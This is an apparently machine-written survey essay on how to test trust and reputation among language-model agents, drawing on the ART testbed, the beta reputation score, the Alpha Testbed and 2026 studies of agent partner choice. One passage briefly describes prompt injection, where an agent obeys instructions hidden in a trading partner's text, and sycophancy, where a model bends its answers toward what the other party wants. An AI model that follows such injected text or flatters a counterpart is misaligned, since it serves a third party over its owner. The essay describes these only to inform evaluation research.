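# Testing trust and reputation among language-model agents: lessons from earlier agent testbeds

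## Trust models, reputation systems and the testbeds that compared them

An agent is a program that acts on someone's behalf without step-by-step instructions, and a multi-agent system is a setting in which many agents deal with one another. The agents usually have different owners with different interests. One may pay another for goods, data or work and get nothing usable in return, so each needs a way to tell reliable partners from unreliable ones. Researchers have worked on this problem since the mid-1990s, and from 2005 they also built shared simulations to find out which of their many solutions worked best. The best known, the Agent Reputation and Trust (ART) testbed, was used in three international competitions. Developers now build agents on language models, and those agents have begun to hire, pay and rate one another. Anyone testing how well they judge each other faces much the same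 choices as the builders of ART.

### Trust models and reputation systems

A *trust model* is a method that combines an agent's own experience with other agents' reports to estimate how another agent will behave. Jelenc, Hermoso and colleagues (2013), in *Decision making matters*, define it as a function that takes the current time, a set of experiences and a set of opinions, and returns a trust value for each agent and service. An experience records whom the agent dealt with, for which service, when, and how well the deal went. An opinion records what a third agent reported about a possible partner, and how uncertain that report was. Each service has its own trust value because an agent that delivers books on time may still be a poor judge of paintings. Trust values can be probabilities, grades or something else, as long as any two can be ranked.

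A *reputation system*, such as eBay's seller ratings, collects and shares reports on agents' past conduct. *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) divides such a system into an engine, which computes the ratings, and a propagation mechanism, which delivers them to whoever needs them. eBay keeps its ratings on a central server, whereas in a decentralised system every agent keeps its own records and asks others for theirs.

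"Trust" and "reputation" overlap in much of the literature. *DART* (Salehi-Abari and White) uses "trust" for one agent's expectation about another, based on their past encounters, and "reputation" for a view based on information from other individuals. Most trust models combine the two, in different ways. *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper* (Kerr and Cohen, 2009) describes several models. In one by Tran and Cohen, a buyer learns only from its own purchases. In TRAVOS, a model from 2006, a buyer starts from its own experience and asks others only when that experience is too limited for a confident estimate. It then discounts each report according to the reporter's past accuracy. In a model by Yu and Singh, an agent asks its neighbours, who can answer or refer it to neighbours of their own.

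An agent's *decision rule* turns its trust estimates into choices, such as whom to deal with. One rule is to always buy from the seller with the highest estimate. Another is to occasionally buy from sellers the agent has never tried. Most published trust models lack such a rule, as Jelenc and colleagues point out, so whoever tests the model has to supply one.

### The beta reputation score

Jøsang and Ismail's score is simple enough to work out by hand, and later researchers often included it when they compared trust models. In its basic form it is

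score = (honest + 1) / (honest + cheated + 2)

where *honest* and *cheated* count the past deals in which the agent kept its word or broke it. Jøsang and Ismail give the example of seven good outcomes and one bad one. The score is (7 + 1) / (7 + 1 + 2), or 0.8, a little below the raw share of good outcomes, which is 0.875.

Adding the extra 1 and 2 is equivalent to starting every agent with one imaginary honest deal and one imaginary dishonest deal. A newcomer therefore scores 0.5, and an agent with a single honest deal scores 0.67 instead of the raw share of 1. The formula comes from elementary statistics. If every possible rate of honesty between 0 and 1 is equally likely before any deals, then after the deals the probabilities of the different rates follow a curve called the beta distribution, and the score is the mean of that curve. The curve contains more information than the score.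 An agent with 79 honest deals and 19 dishonest ones also scores 0.8, but its curve is much narrower because there is far more evidence.

The system includes other agents' reports by adding their counts to the totals. If a second buyer reports three honest and three dishonest deals with the same seller, the totals become ten honest and four dishonest, and the score falls to 11/16, about 0.69. Jøsang and Ismail also let the system give less weight to reports from agents with a poor reputation.

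Another refinement accounts for agents whose behavior changes over time. Before recording each new deal, the system multiplies the old counts by a "forgetting factor" between 0 and 1. A factor of 1 keeps every past deal at full weight, and a factor of 0 counts only the latest deal. With a factor of 0.5, seven honest deals followed by one dishonest deal give a score of about 0.50, while the reverse order gives about 0.75. Without forgetting, order makes no difference and both histories score 0.8.

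### Why researchers built a common testbed

Designers who proposed a new trust model usually built a small simulation to compare it with a few older ones. The new model tended to win, which Jelenc and colleagues attributed to the simulations being designed to bring out its features. Results from different simulations were also hard to compare, because the models represented trust in different ways and the designers measured success differently.

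A *testbed* is a common simulated environment, with fixed rules and measures, in which researchers can compare trust models. Fullam, Klos and colleagues presented theirs in *A specification of the Agent Reputation and Trust (ART) testbed* at AAMAS, the main conference on multi-agent systems, in Utrecht in July 2005. It was meant to be both a competition forum, where researchers could compare their methods under objective measures, and a set of tools with adjustable parameters for running experiments that others could easily repeat.

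The competitions took place alongside the same conference in each of the next three years. Carbo and Molina-Lopez (2010), in *An extension of a fuzzy reputation agent trust model (AFRAS)*, list the venues as Hakodate, Japan, in 2006; Honolulu in 2007; and Estoril, Portugal, in 2008. The 2006 competition drew 17 entries, and the winner, from the University of Southampton, finished about 28% ahead of its closest rival in the final.

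### One turn of the ART game

The entrants in ART play art appraisers. The simulator generates the clients and their paintings, and stores each painting's true value. Every painting belongs to one of ten eras. At the start, the simulator assigns each appraiser a private level of expertise in each era, which stays fixed. An appraiser that is good on one era may be nearly useless on another, so it has a reason to consult its rivals.

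A turn begins when clients bring their paintings and pay $100 for each appraisal. An appraiser can buy a rival's opinion of a painting for $10 and a reputation report for $1, according to Sukthankar's 2008 university lecture slides, *Agent Reputation and Trust Testbed*. One client's fee thus covers ten opinions or a hundred reports.

A reputation report is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the seller's view of another appraiser's expertise in a particular era. The seller may decline the request, and if it accepts, it need not send its real view. Opinions work similarly. Under the 2008 rules, the buyer first asks how certain the rival is about paintings of that era, receives another number between 0 and 1, and then decides whether to pay. The rival reports its own certainty, so this number can be false too.

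The seller of an opinion also decides how much to spend on producing it, and the quality depends on that sum. Teacy, Huynh and colleagues, in *The ART of IAM*, the Southampton team's account of its 2006 entry, give the formula. The typical error of an appraisal, as a fraction of the painting's true value, is

error = s + 0.5 / C

where C is the amount spent in dollars and s stands for the appraiser's expertise in that era, running from 0.1 for the best to 1 for the worst. (The error here is a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread.) A top expert who spends $5 will typically miss by 20% of the painting's value. The same expert can pocket nearly all of the $10 fee by spending ten cents, and the typical error is then 510%. A seller can also simply misreport its appraisal.

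The appraiser assigns a weight to each opinion it receives and to its own estimate, and the simulator computes the weighted average. Entrants cannot combine the opinions in any other way. When the errors are independent and the opinions honest, the best weights are proportional to one over the square of each error. If an appraiser's own error is 40% and it buys an opinion with an error of 20%, it should give its own estimate a weight of 0.2 and the rival's 0.8. The combined error is then about 18%, lower than either alone. If the rival had spent only ten cents on that opinion and the appraiser used the same weights, the final appraisal would typically miss by about four times the painting's value. The appraiser therefore needs a trust model to estimate how good each rival's opinions are and to detect rivals that lie.

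At the end of each turn, the simulator compares the final appraisals with the true values. The total number of clients is fixed, and the more accurate appraisers get a larger share of them in the next turn. Appraisers earn $100 fees from clients by being accurate and $10 fees from rivals by having a reputation for good opinions, but the money they spend on accuracy reduces their bank balance. The game runs for a set number of turns, which the entrants don't know in advance. The appraiser with the highest bank balance at the end wins.

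### Three later testbeds

Other researchers built their own testbeds after ART. Kerr and Cohen wanted to study cheating by sellers and found ART unsuitable because every agent in it both buys and sells and all transactions have the same price. Their alternative grew into TREET, the Trust and Reputation Experimentation and Evaluation Testbed (2010), a simulated marketplace in which sellers may take a buyer's money and ship nothing, and the buyer finds out only some days later.

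DART, which Salehi-Abari and White described in a May 2010 report, replaces the marketplace with a network of agents that play repeated rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Between rounds, agents can ask their neighbours about third parties and introduce agents to one another.

In 2013, Jelenc and colleagues presented the full version of the Alpha Testbed, which simulates every agent except the one under test and can give each trust model the same experiences and opinions. They used it to show that changing the decision rule can alter how well a trust model performs.

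### Why the question has returned

A *language-model agent* is a program in which a language model chooses the actions, usually with tools and a memory. The *scaffold* is the code, prompts, tools and memory around the model that make it an agent. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents that hold funds or payment credentials, plan their own transactions and carry them out without a person approving each one. Such an agent can negotiate with another agent and buy a service from it.

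The rules for dealings between agents are still being developed. Agent-to-Agent (A2A), a protocol from Google, lets agents from different organisations find each other and work together. Each agent publishes a card with its own description of its skills. ERC-8004, a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain, goes further. *Inter-Agent Trust Models* (Hu and Rong, 2025) describes its public registries for agents' identities, feedback on their conduct and checks of their work, which are meant to let an agent choose a partner it has never dealt with. A second Ethereum proposal, ERC-8183, followed in March 2026. It defines a job with a client, a provider and an evaluator who rules on the result, which can then be added to the ERC-8004 reputation record. Its proposers pointed to more than $3 million in payments between agents on a single platform, Virtuals, with no escrow or verification, though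 Mao and colleagues note that nobody has audited the figure. Both proposals were still drafts in early 2026.

Hu and Rong distinguish six foundations on which such protocols can build: reputation, credentials from a third party, an agent's own claims, cryptographic proof, money that a cheater forfeits, and technical limits on what an agent can do. They conclude that none is enough by itself. The reputation part comes directly from the older research, and they name the beta system and TRAVOS among its predecessors.

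The agents themselves have changed in four ways that matter for testing.

ART's appraisers exchanged numbers, apart from payments and fixed types of request, and the simulator carried every message. Language-model agents read free text from their trading partners, and that text can change what they do. Hu and Rong describe two forms of this. In prompt injection, an agent follows instructions contained in a text as if they came from its owner. In sycophancy, language models tend to adapt their answers to what the other party seems to want.

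Developers today build large numbers of agents on a few language models, so two agents with different owners, names and instructions may run on the same model. The entrants of 2006, by contrast, were separate programs, each with its own trust model and spending strategy.

An identity is easy to copy. Jøsang and Ismail warned in 2002 about people changing names to escape a bad record. A language-model agent consists largely of a model, which its operator typically rents, and a scaffold. The operator can duplicate the scaffold in moments and give every copy a new name.

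Finally, a program can sometimes check whether an agent did what it promised. The ART simulator always had the right answer because it had generated the paintings, while an eBay rating depends on the other party's word. Work by language-model agents falls between the two. If an agent writes code, a program can test it. For some computations, ERC-8004 provides for other parties to repeat the work with their own money at stake, or for a cryptographic proof that the result is correct. No such test exists for a market analysis or a logo. For these jobs, the Agent Commerce Protocol on the Virtuals platform holds the payment in escrow until another agent has evaluated the work.

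## Choosing what to measure: trust estimates, partner choices or earnings

A test of trust among agents can score how well an agent's trust estimates match other agents' actual behavior, the quality of the partners it chooses, or how much it earns. The ART testbed scored agents by their earnings, and it then proved hard to tell what the winners were good at.

### What the bank balance in ART measured

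An appraiser in ART can make money in several ways. It can use a good trust model to consult the right rivals and weight their opinions well. It can also find the most profitable amount to spend on its own appraisals, or sell many cheaply produced opinions, neither of which takes much judgement of other agents. Suppose two appraisers have identical trust models and each sells 20 opinions in a turn at $10 apiece. If one spends $1 producing each opinion and the other spends $5, the first finishes the turn $80 ahead. Its opinions are worse, so it may lose customers later, but either way the gap between their balances is unrelated to how well they judge their rivals.

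Jelenc and colleagues cite the competition organisers' observation that the most successful entrants had concentrated less on trust models than on how to invest their earnings. The 2006 winner, for example, searched for the best spending level. A high balance showed that an agent had played the whole game well, but not how much its trust model had contributed.

The organisers proposed testing the roles separately. In a test of buyers, for example, every appraiser could have the same budget and sell nothing, so that only the choice and weighting of opinions would affect the result. But even a buyer has to turn its trust estimates into choices, so a score based on those choices depends on both the trust model and the decision rule. Jelenc and colleagues built the Alpha Testbed to find out how much the decision rule affects such scores.

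### Two formulas from the Alpha Testbed

Every simulated agent in the Alpha Testbed has a *capability* between 0 and 1, which is the typical quality of the service it provides. The agent under test never sees these numbers. The testbed uses them to compute two scores.

*Accuracy* measures whether the trust model ranks the agents in the right order. For every pair of agents with different capabilities, the testbed checks whether the more capable one has the higher trust value. With n agents,

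accuracy = 1/2 + (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / (n × (n − 1))

A perfect ranking scores 1 and a fully reversed one scores 0. A model that gives every agent the same trust value scores 0.5, because tied pairs count as neither right nor wrong. The formula uses only the order of the agents because some trust models produce grades instead of numbers.

For example, a trust model might rate three agents with capabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 as "average", "bad" and "good" respectively. The model correctly ranks the 0.9 agent above the other two but wrongly ranks the 0.1 agent above the 0.5 agent. Two pairs are right and one is wrong, so the accuracy is 1/2 + (2 − 1)/(3 × 2), or 2/3.

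*Utility* measures the partners the agent actually chose against the best it could have had:

utility = total capability of the chosen partners / total capability of the best available partners

If the agent deals once with each of the three, its utility is (0.1 + 0.5 + 0.9)/(0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9), or about 0.56. If it deals three times with the agent rated "good", its utility is 1, although the ranking behind that choice was only 2/3 accurate.

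### How a new decision rule reordered the trust models

Jelenc and colleagues tested five trust models, each with two rules for choosing a partner. Under *maximal selection*, the agent always chooses the partner it trusts most. Under *probabilistic selection*, it chooses at random, with chances in proportion to the trust values, so a partner with a trust value of 0.8 is twice as likely to be chosen as one with 0.4.

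The five models included the beta reputation system and TRAVOS. A third, by Yu, Singh and Sycara, soon ignores agents whose reports turn out to be wrong. A fourth, by Abdul-Rahman and Hailes, sorts agents into four grades and learns to correct for reporters who consistently rate others too low. The fifth, EigenTrust, was designed for file-sharing networks and combines opinions from everyone in the network. It was the only model whose designers had supplied decision rules, and the experimenters used both rules for the other four models too.

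The simulation had 100 agents, whose capabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1 and stayed fixed for the whole run. More capable agents were more likely to report honestly. Dishonest agents reported the opposite of their real view, so a view of 0.9 was reported as 0.1. Each run lasted 500 steps, and the experimenters averaged the results of 30 runs with different random seeds.

TRAVOS and EigenTrust accept only "good" or "bad" outcomes, so the experimenters had to choose how good a deal must be to count as good. They tried thresholds of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and made similar adjustments to the cut-offs between Abdul-Rahman and Hailes's grades. These are the results with the middle settings:

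| Trust model | Accuracy, maximal | Utility, maximal | Accuracy, probabilistic | Utility, probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu, Singh and Sycara | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.65 |
| Abdul-Rahman and Hailes | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Beta reputation system | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.56 |
| TRAVOS | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| EigenTrust | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

On utility, the Yu, Singh and Sycara model came first under maximal selection and EigenTrust came last, but EigenTrust came first under probabilistic selection. Six of the ten pairs of models swapped places between the two utility rankings, giving a rank correlation of −0.2 on a scale from −1 (opposite order) to 1 (same order). Someone using a testbed with only one of these selection methods built in would have chosen a different model depending on which method it was.

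The decision rule determines what evidence the trust model receives. An agent can *exploit* what it knows by returning to a partner that has served it well, or *explore* by trying others. Maximal selection, which always picks the most trusted partner, explores very little. Jelenc and colleagues describe how this can keep a buyer that uses TRAVOS from finding better partners. Suppose early reports favour an agent with a capability of 0.75. If the threshold for a good deal is 0.5, nearly every deal with that agent counts as good, so its trust value keeps rising and the buyer never tries the better agents.

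EigenTrust is affected more because it weights each report by how much the buyer trusts the reporter as a service provider. A buyer that has tried few agents may misjudge the reporters and so give weight to the wrong reports. Some EigenTrust runs under maximal selection went very well and others very badly. Probabilistic selection made the buyer try more agents, and all five models became more accurate. TRAVOS improved the most, from 0.55 to 0.87.

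EigenTrust then beat models with much better rankings because of how each model spaces out its trust values, not because of exploration. EigenTrust gives a trust value of zero to any agent with more bad outcomes than good ones, which here means roughly the worse half of the population. Under probabilistic selection, a buyer almost never chooses those agents. A buyer that picked at random from the better half would score about 0.76 on utility, so EigenTrust could reach its winning 0.71 without distinguishing good agents from excellent ones. The beta system's values cluster around 0.5. If the best agent has a value of 0.6 and the worst 0.4, the buyer picks the best only one and a half times as often as the worst. The beta system's ranking was nearly the best of the five, but its utility of 0.56 was barely above the roughly 0.5 a buyer would get by choosing at random from all agents.

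The experiment tested five models in a single scenario, and probabilistic selection was a poor choice for four of them, lowering each one's utility by between 0.18 and 0.30. Stretching the beta system's trust values further apart would probably have removed much of its disadvantage. The experiment therefore shows that an organiser can change the winner by changing what looks like a technical detail of the test, but it doesn't show which trust model is best.

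Jelenc and colleagues recommend scoring the trust estimates directly, with the testbed choosing the partners so that every trust model learns from the same experiences. This makes the comparison fair, but their accuracy formula penalises confusing two terrible agents as much as confusing the two best, and a buyer cares mostly about the best. With the high threshold and maximal selection, TRAVOS had the highest utility, 0.96, with an accuracy of only 0.54. Recognising very capable agents was enough to achieve high utility, even though TRAVOS could recognise little else.

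Researchers still rank trust models by earnings under one shared decision rule. In *Trust-Aware Reinforcement Learning Agents in the Iterated Prisoners’ Dilemma*, Babashov and Gini (2026) compared five trust mechanisms in agents that learn by trial and error, playing against 47 opponent strategies. A mechanism modelled on TRAVOS and one that used only other agents' reports tied for first place with an average payoff of 63.319, and their averages were also identical against each of the five groups of opponents. The shared rule probably turned two different sets of estimates into the same moves. If so, the payoffs cannot be used to tell which estimates were better.

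### The scaffold as decision rule

A language-model agent usually has no formula that turns trust into choices. The language model chooses, guided by the instructions in its scaffold, so those instructions largely serve as the decision rule. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest counterpart so far to the Alpha Testbed experiment. Five agents negotiate over a project, and a deal needs four votes. One agent secretly wants no deal. After each game the agents update their trust scores for one another, and they carry only these scores into the next game. Each series has 20 games, and the researchers ran ten series per condition.

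Some agents received only their trust scores, while others also received instructions on how to use them when proposing and voting. In the most informative condition, the researchers took the scores that agents had formed without instructions and gave them to agents with instructions. This kept the model and the trust estimates the same, so only the instructions differed.

In groups with one hard bargainer, the guidance raised the share of Grok-4.1-Fast games that ended in a deal by 16.5 to 30.5 percentage points, depending on how the agents computed trust. The largest gain, from 35.5% to 66%, came with scores from the beta reputation system. In groups with two hard bargainers, the gains were between 3.5 and 8 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

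The researchers also tested the guidance with meaningless scores, to see whether it helped regardless of what the scores were. When every score was fixed at 0.5, agreement fell below that of agents with no trust scores in three of four comparisons. Random scores made no clear difference. The agents needed both informative scores and instructions for using them.

Accurate estimates didn't guarantee a large benefit either. Gemini-2.5-Flash made the most accurate trust estimates, and in the groups with two hard bargainers it singled out the saboteur in about 98% of assessments when it chose its own criteria. Yet its largest gain in agreement over having no trust scores was 16 points, compared with 23 for Grok. Gemini therefore ranks above Grok on detection but below it on the gain in agreement.

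An agent can also raise the agreement rate by accepting terms that are bad for it. GPT-5.4-Mini with reasoning switched off reached a deal in 99.5% of games, but in 67.8% of games the deal was invalid because an agent had accepted less than its own minimum. Sarker and colleagues left such models out of their main analysis.

Better partner choices may also fail to produce better results. In *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult Without a Detected Gain*, Chu, Joseph and colleagues (2026) gave six agents one passage each and asked them all the same question. Two of the passages contained relevant evidence and the other four were distractions. Over three rounds, each agent could read another's answer and revise its own. A conventional learning algorithm, separate from the language model, chose whom to consult. After 40 practice questions, the researchers compared agents that kept the algorithm's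 record of who had been useful with agents that started afresh.

The agents with a record consulted other well-informed agents more often, by 4.9 percentage points with the model Qwen3-32B and 4.1 points with Gemma-4-31B. The experiment detected no improvement in their final answers. The estimated change in answer score was −1.3 points for Qwen and +0.2 for Gemma, and both margins of error included zero. With Qwen, the agents with a record saw answers better than their own more often. But an agent must also recognise a better answer and adopt it, and a measure of partner choice does not show whether it does.

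### Asking agents whom they trust

The easiest way to measure trust among language-model agents is to ask them for a rating, but a language model can produce one rating when asked and act on something else. Older trust models did not have this problem because their decision rules used the same number they reported.

Buyl, Fettach and colleagues, in *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models*, tested whether trust ratings correlate with behaviour. They paired two copies of the same model and tried 24 ways of building trust between them, including small talk, prewritten friendly conversations and instructions describing a long collaboration. They then measured trust with an 18-question psychological questionnaire, investment games in which one copy decides how much money to hand to the other, and attempts at persuasion. The persuasion test used the same arguments every time,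 so only the relationship could make them more convincing.

The three measures don't seem to capture the same thing, because tactics that raised questionnaire scores did not consistently raise investments or persuasion. Across the 24 tactics, the rank correlations with questionnaire scores ran from −0.04 to −0.54 for investments and from −0.34 to 0.13 for persuasion. The two persuasion tests, one on contentious questions and one on politicians, correlated with each other at 0.88, so the measures weren't simply noisy. Buyl and colleagues suspect that the stated trust comes mostly from social cues and sycophancy.

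They used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3, which newer models have since overtaken. Their agents also had no memory of earlier dealings and no reputation scores, so they had little evidence on which to base trust. Ratings might match behaviour more closely when agents have a record to judge.

In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) did supply track records, but only in half of their study. They first asked eight models to rate their trust in human experts and algorithms from 1 to 100. Every model rated the humans higher, by between 5 and 31 points on average. They then showed the models ten past predictions from a human and ten from an algorithm, along with the correct answers, and asked them to bet on one. Each was the better predictor in half of the trials, with 90% accuracy against 50%, so an ideal bettor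 would have backed each half of the time. The models favoured the algorithm in all six tasks, choosing it 69.9% of the time in one of them. The main results come from mid-2024 models. Some of the contrast may also come from the lack of a track record in the rating questions, rather than from a difference between how models rate and how they bet. The study still gives reason not to use a model's ratings to predict its bets.

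Agents' explanations after the fact have a similar weakness. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) found that agents' accounts of who was responsible for a decision were largely unrelated to how far they had compromised.

A tester can instead observe trust in behaviour. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) measures how much of its limited budget an agent spends on checking a teammate's work. An agent might check little because it trusts the teammate or because it is careless with everyone. The study therefore compares each model with a version of itself that has no memory of earlier games, and counts as trust only the reduction in checking that results from the teammate's record.

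### Scoring the process as well as the outcome

Behaviour can mislead too, because a careless agent may get lucky. Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* therefore gives two scores to an agent that negotiates for a user. The agent's task is either to arrange a meeting with another agent whose preferences are the reverse of the user's, or to haggle with a seller over a price.

*Outcome optimality* is the share of the available value that the agent wins for its user. If the seller would accept any price above $60 and the user would pay up to $100, a deal at $60 scores 1, a deal at $100 scores 0 and a deal at $90 scores 0.25. *Due diligence* is the share of steps at which the agent does what a fixed "reasonable agent" program would have done in the same position, such as checking the calendar before replying or making a counter-offer before conceding. Microsoft splits each score at 0.5 and labels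 the four combinations:

| | Low due diligence | High due diligence |
|---|---|---|
| **Good outcome** | Lucky | Robust |
| **Poor outcome** | Negligent | Ineffective |

The agents nearly always completed the task, but in the marketplace all four models got almost none of the available value, so the outcome score alone barely distinguished them. Their due diligence differed more clearly. GPT-4.1 was negligent in 95% of marketplace tasks, meaning it skipped the work, while GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash were ineffective in roughly 90%, meaning they did the work without success. A developer would respond differently to these two failures. The effect of changing the scaffold again depended on the model. Telling the agents to consult every source and push for the best result helped GPT-5.4 most, adding 0.21 to its outcome score in scheduling and 0.12 in the marketplace, but did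 almost nothing for GPT-4.1.

The process score depends on the program chosen as the standard, so an agent with a cleverer strategy would score lower for departing from it. Microsoft attributes diligent failure to a lack of capability, but the marketplace results would look much the same if the "reasonable agent" were a poor negotiator. Every task is a single encounter with no reputations, so the benchmark does not test trust models. A test of reputation could use the same method, for example by recording whether an agent looked up a seller's record before paying as well as whether the seller delivered.

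### Matching the measure to the question

A workable rule is to score the part of the agent that the test is meant to compare and hold constant everything else that could affect the score.

Comparing trust models means giving each one the same histories and scoring its estimates before it acts on them. *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) includes a simple version of this test for language models, which measures how often a model identifies the most reliable of four peers from past interactions. Most models did so more than 90% of the time on one set of exam questions. On a harder set, two small models fell to between 40% and 52.5%, compared with 25% for guessing. If users will deal only with the top-ranked agents, a score like this one for finding the best agent is more useful than a score for the whole ranking.

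To compare decision rules or scaffolds, a tester should keep the trust estimates fixed while changing the instructions, as in Sarker and colleagues' experiment. The tester must also know the right choice. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) uses 324 scenarios that specify how a partner behaves, what the agent can do and what each action costs, so a tester can see whether the agent relied on the partner too much or too little.

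Earnings are a sensible measure for someone choosing a finished agent to spend real money, because they reflect how the whole agent performs. They are preferably paired with a process score, which helps identify agents that earned well by luck. The result applies only to that model with that scaffold in that market, so the buyer needs a new test after a change to the prompt.

Testers should score an agent's stated ratings separately when other agents will rely on them, as in a registry that collects feedback, by comparing each rating with what the rated agent did. Testing an agent's ratings does not replace testing whom it will pay.

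## Building a setting in which reputation affects the outcome

The designers of the ART testbed let every appraiser buy and sell reputation reports, but the entrants hardly used them. Teacy and colleagues broke down the spending of the five 2006 finalists and found that four had spent nothing on reports. For the fifth, Nanyang Technological University's Neil, reports made up 1.16% of costs, or about $159 a game, which is fewer than three $1 reports a turn. None of the 2007 finalists exchanged reports.

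A test can therefore include a working reputation system yet reveal almost nothing about it. An organiser has to build a setting in which agents need to know what others have learned, and then check that this knowledge changed the results.

### Why the finalists ignored reputation reports

*Evolutionary-inspired approach to compare trust models in agent simulations* (Carbo and Molina, 2015) reports that the 2006 software could run at most five agents per game. Each finalist therefore had only four rivals to learn about, over 60 turns.

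Learning how accurate rivals were was also cheap. The average finalist took in about $2,090 a turn. Buying one opinion from every rival in each of the ten eras cost $400, about a fifth of that, and the buyer could also use the opinions in its appraisals. The Southampton agent received nearly 18 opinions a turn from Sabatini, an entry from Madrid, with a typical error of 64% of the painting's value. Opinions from Frost, another finalist, had a typical error of about 378 times the painting's value. After a few opinions that bad, an agent does not need to pay a third party to warn it about the sender.

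Agents may even have gained some direct experience for free, because all five finalists sent more opinions than they were paid for. Teacy and colleagues could not tell whether the fault lay in the testbed or in the agents.

Rivals' statements of certainty were another free source of information for appraisers. An appraiser could learn much the same thing from them as from a reputation report, and they came from the agent that knew its own expertise. The simulator revealed each painting's true value at the end of the turn, so a buyer could soon learn whose statements to believe.

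Finally, the rules did not define what a reputation score meant, beyond requiring a number between 0 and 1. The Southampton agent calculated its scores as

score = 1 − error / 1.5

with a minimum of 0, where *error* is the rated appraiser's typical error. An appraiser with a typical error of 75% would score 0.5. Another honest agent might base its scores on the variance, which is the square of that error, and divide by the square of 1.5. The same appraiser would then score 0.75. A buyer would have to work out each seller's formula before it could compare their reports, and it might also receive deliberate nonsense. The Southampton agent sent random scores to rivals it had classed as cheats.

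Teacy and colleagues concluded that reputation is most valuable when direct experience is hard to get and the scores have a clear meaning, but neither condition held in the 2006 final.

### Why the changes of 2007 did not help

The 2007 competition allowed larger games, and Carbo and Molina later ran its 16 entrants together in a single game. Buying one opinion from each of 15 rivals in every era costs $1,500, which is still less than the average 2006 finalist earned in a turn. The larger group made direct experience more expensive, but not by enough to make an appraiser depend on reports.

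The organisers also let an appraiser's expertise change during a game, although Carbo and Molina date this rule to the 2008 version. Appraisers could no longer learn a rival's quality once and rely on it for the rest of the game. But reputation reports could also go out of date, because they described opinions the seller had already received. A statement of certainty could reflect the rival's current expertise, and it was still free. The rule therefore probably made fresh information more valuable without giving appraisers a reason to get it from reputation reports.

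### When a report is worth buying

A report is worth buying if the buyer expects to earn more with it, after paying for it, than by making its best choice without it.

Suppose a buyer pays $10 in advance for a job it values at $15. An honest seller does the work, which leaves the buyer $5 better off. A cheat takes the money and does no work, so the buyer loses $10. Half of the sellers are cheats, and a report on any seller costs $1.

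If the buyer never meets the same seller twice, dealing without reports loses $2.50 per deal on average, so its best choice is to stay out of the market. With perfectly accurate reports it deals only with honest sellers, and for each seller it checks it earns an average of

0.5 × $5 − $1 = $1.50

If the reports are right only 80% of the time, one in five sellers with a favourable report is a cheat. The buyer then earns an average of

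0.5 × (0.8 × $5 − 0.2 × $10) − $1 = $0

With any lower accuracy, it should save its dollar.

Now suppose the buyer needs one job a turn for 60 turns and can return to a seller it likes. Without reports, it meets one cheat on average before it finds an honest seller, and it earns about $285. With perfect reports, it checks two sellers on average, never loses a payment and earns $298. The reports are still worth their cost, but they raise its earnings by less than 5%. An organiser who scored agents by their earnings in this market could easily miss the difference between one that used reputation perfectly and one that ignored it.

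### Giving agents a reason to use reputation

The example suggests that the chance of meeting again matters more than the size of the population. An organiser can calculate that chance before running anything. If five agents pair up at random, an agent that has made ten deals has a 94% chance of having already met its next partner. With 100 agents the chance is about 10%, but other agents could still report on the partner's ten earlier deals. A large population does not prevent repeat meetings if agents can choose their partners and keep returning to the same few. In that case, the organiser can assign partners at random, limit how often two agents may deal, or give each agent several kinds of job that no single partner can do.

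A bad first deal should also cost noticeably more than a report. In ART, an appraiser could limit the damage from an untested rival by giving little weight to the rival's opinion. A buyer that pays in advance for a whole job can't limit its loss this way. The organiser should also check for free substitutes for reputation, such as the certainty statements in ART. With language-model agents, these could include an agent's description of its own skills, or its name if that reveals which model it runs on.

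Ratings need a stated meaning, such as "the share of paid jobs delivered on time". *Exchanging reputation values among heterogeneous agent reputation models* (2007) proposed a more general solution for ART, in which agents with different trust models could exchange reputation values through an ontology, or shared set of defined terms. Language-model agents can explain their ratings in words, but "good work" from two agents may be no easier to compare than two undefined scores. Publishing the facts of each deal avoids this problem, although the agents then have to interpret those facts.

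Turnover can make reputation more or less useful, depending on who leaves. New buyers have no experience of their own, so they gain most from reports on established sellers. But if sellers leave as often as buyers, few of them build up a useful record. Occasional changes in sellers' behaviour can also make reputation more useful, because old first-hand experience becomes unreliable and agents have a reason to seek recent reports. If sellers change faster than reports accumulate, though, the reports don't help either.

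Reputation can also discourage agents from cheating, but this depends on the feedback lag, which is the time between when an agent cheats and when the cheating appears in its record. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave language models a prisoner's dilemma that can be used to calculate how much lag is too much. Two players who cooperate get 2 points each, and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets nothing. After each round there is an 80% chance of another.

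Suppose an agent meets a new partner every round, and everyone cooperates with agents that have a clean record and defects against the rest. An agent that defects gains 1 point now. If its record changes at once, it then loses 1 point in every later round, and the expected number of later rounds is 0.8 / (1 − 0.8), or 4. Cheating is a poor bargain. If its record changes *L* rounds late, the agent can cheat *L* more partners first. Cheating from the start then pays whenever

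0.8^(L + 1) < 0.5

With a lag of two rounds, the left side is 0.51 and honesty is still slightly better. With a lag of three, it is 0.41 and a selfish agent does better by cheating. An organiser who wants to study lag should therefore try lags on both sides of this threshold.

### Running the same test without reputation

The simplest check is to rerun the test without the reputation system and see whether the results change. Everything else should stay the same, including the models, the task instructions, the way agents meet and the number of rounds. If the scores hardly change, the test is not measuring the use of reputation.

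A change in the scores is harder to interpret with language-model agents, because removing the reputation records also shortens the prompt and removes a reminder that other agents are watching. Either of these changes could affect behaviour even if no agent learned anything from the records.

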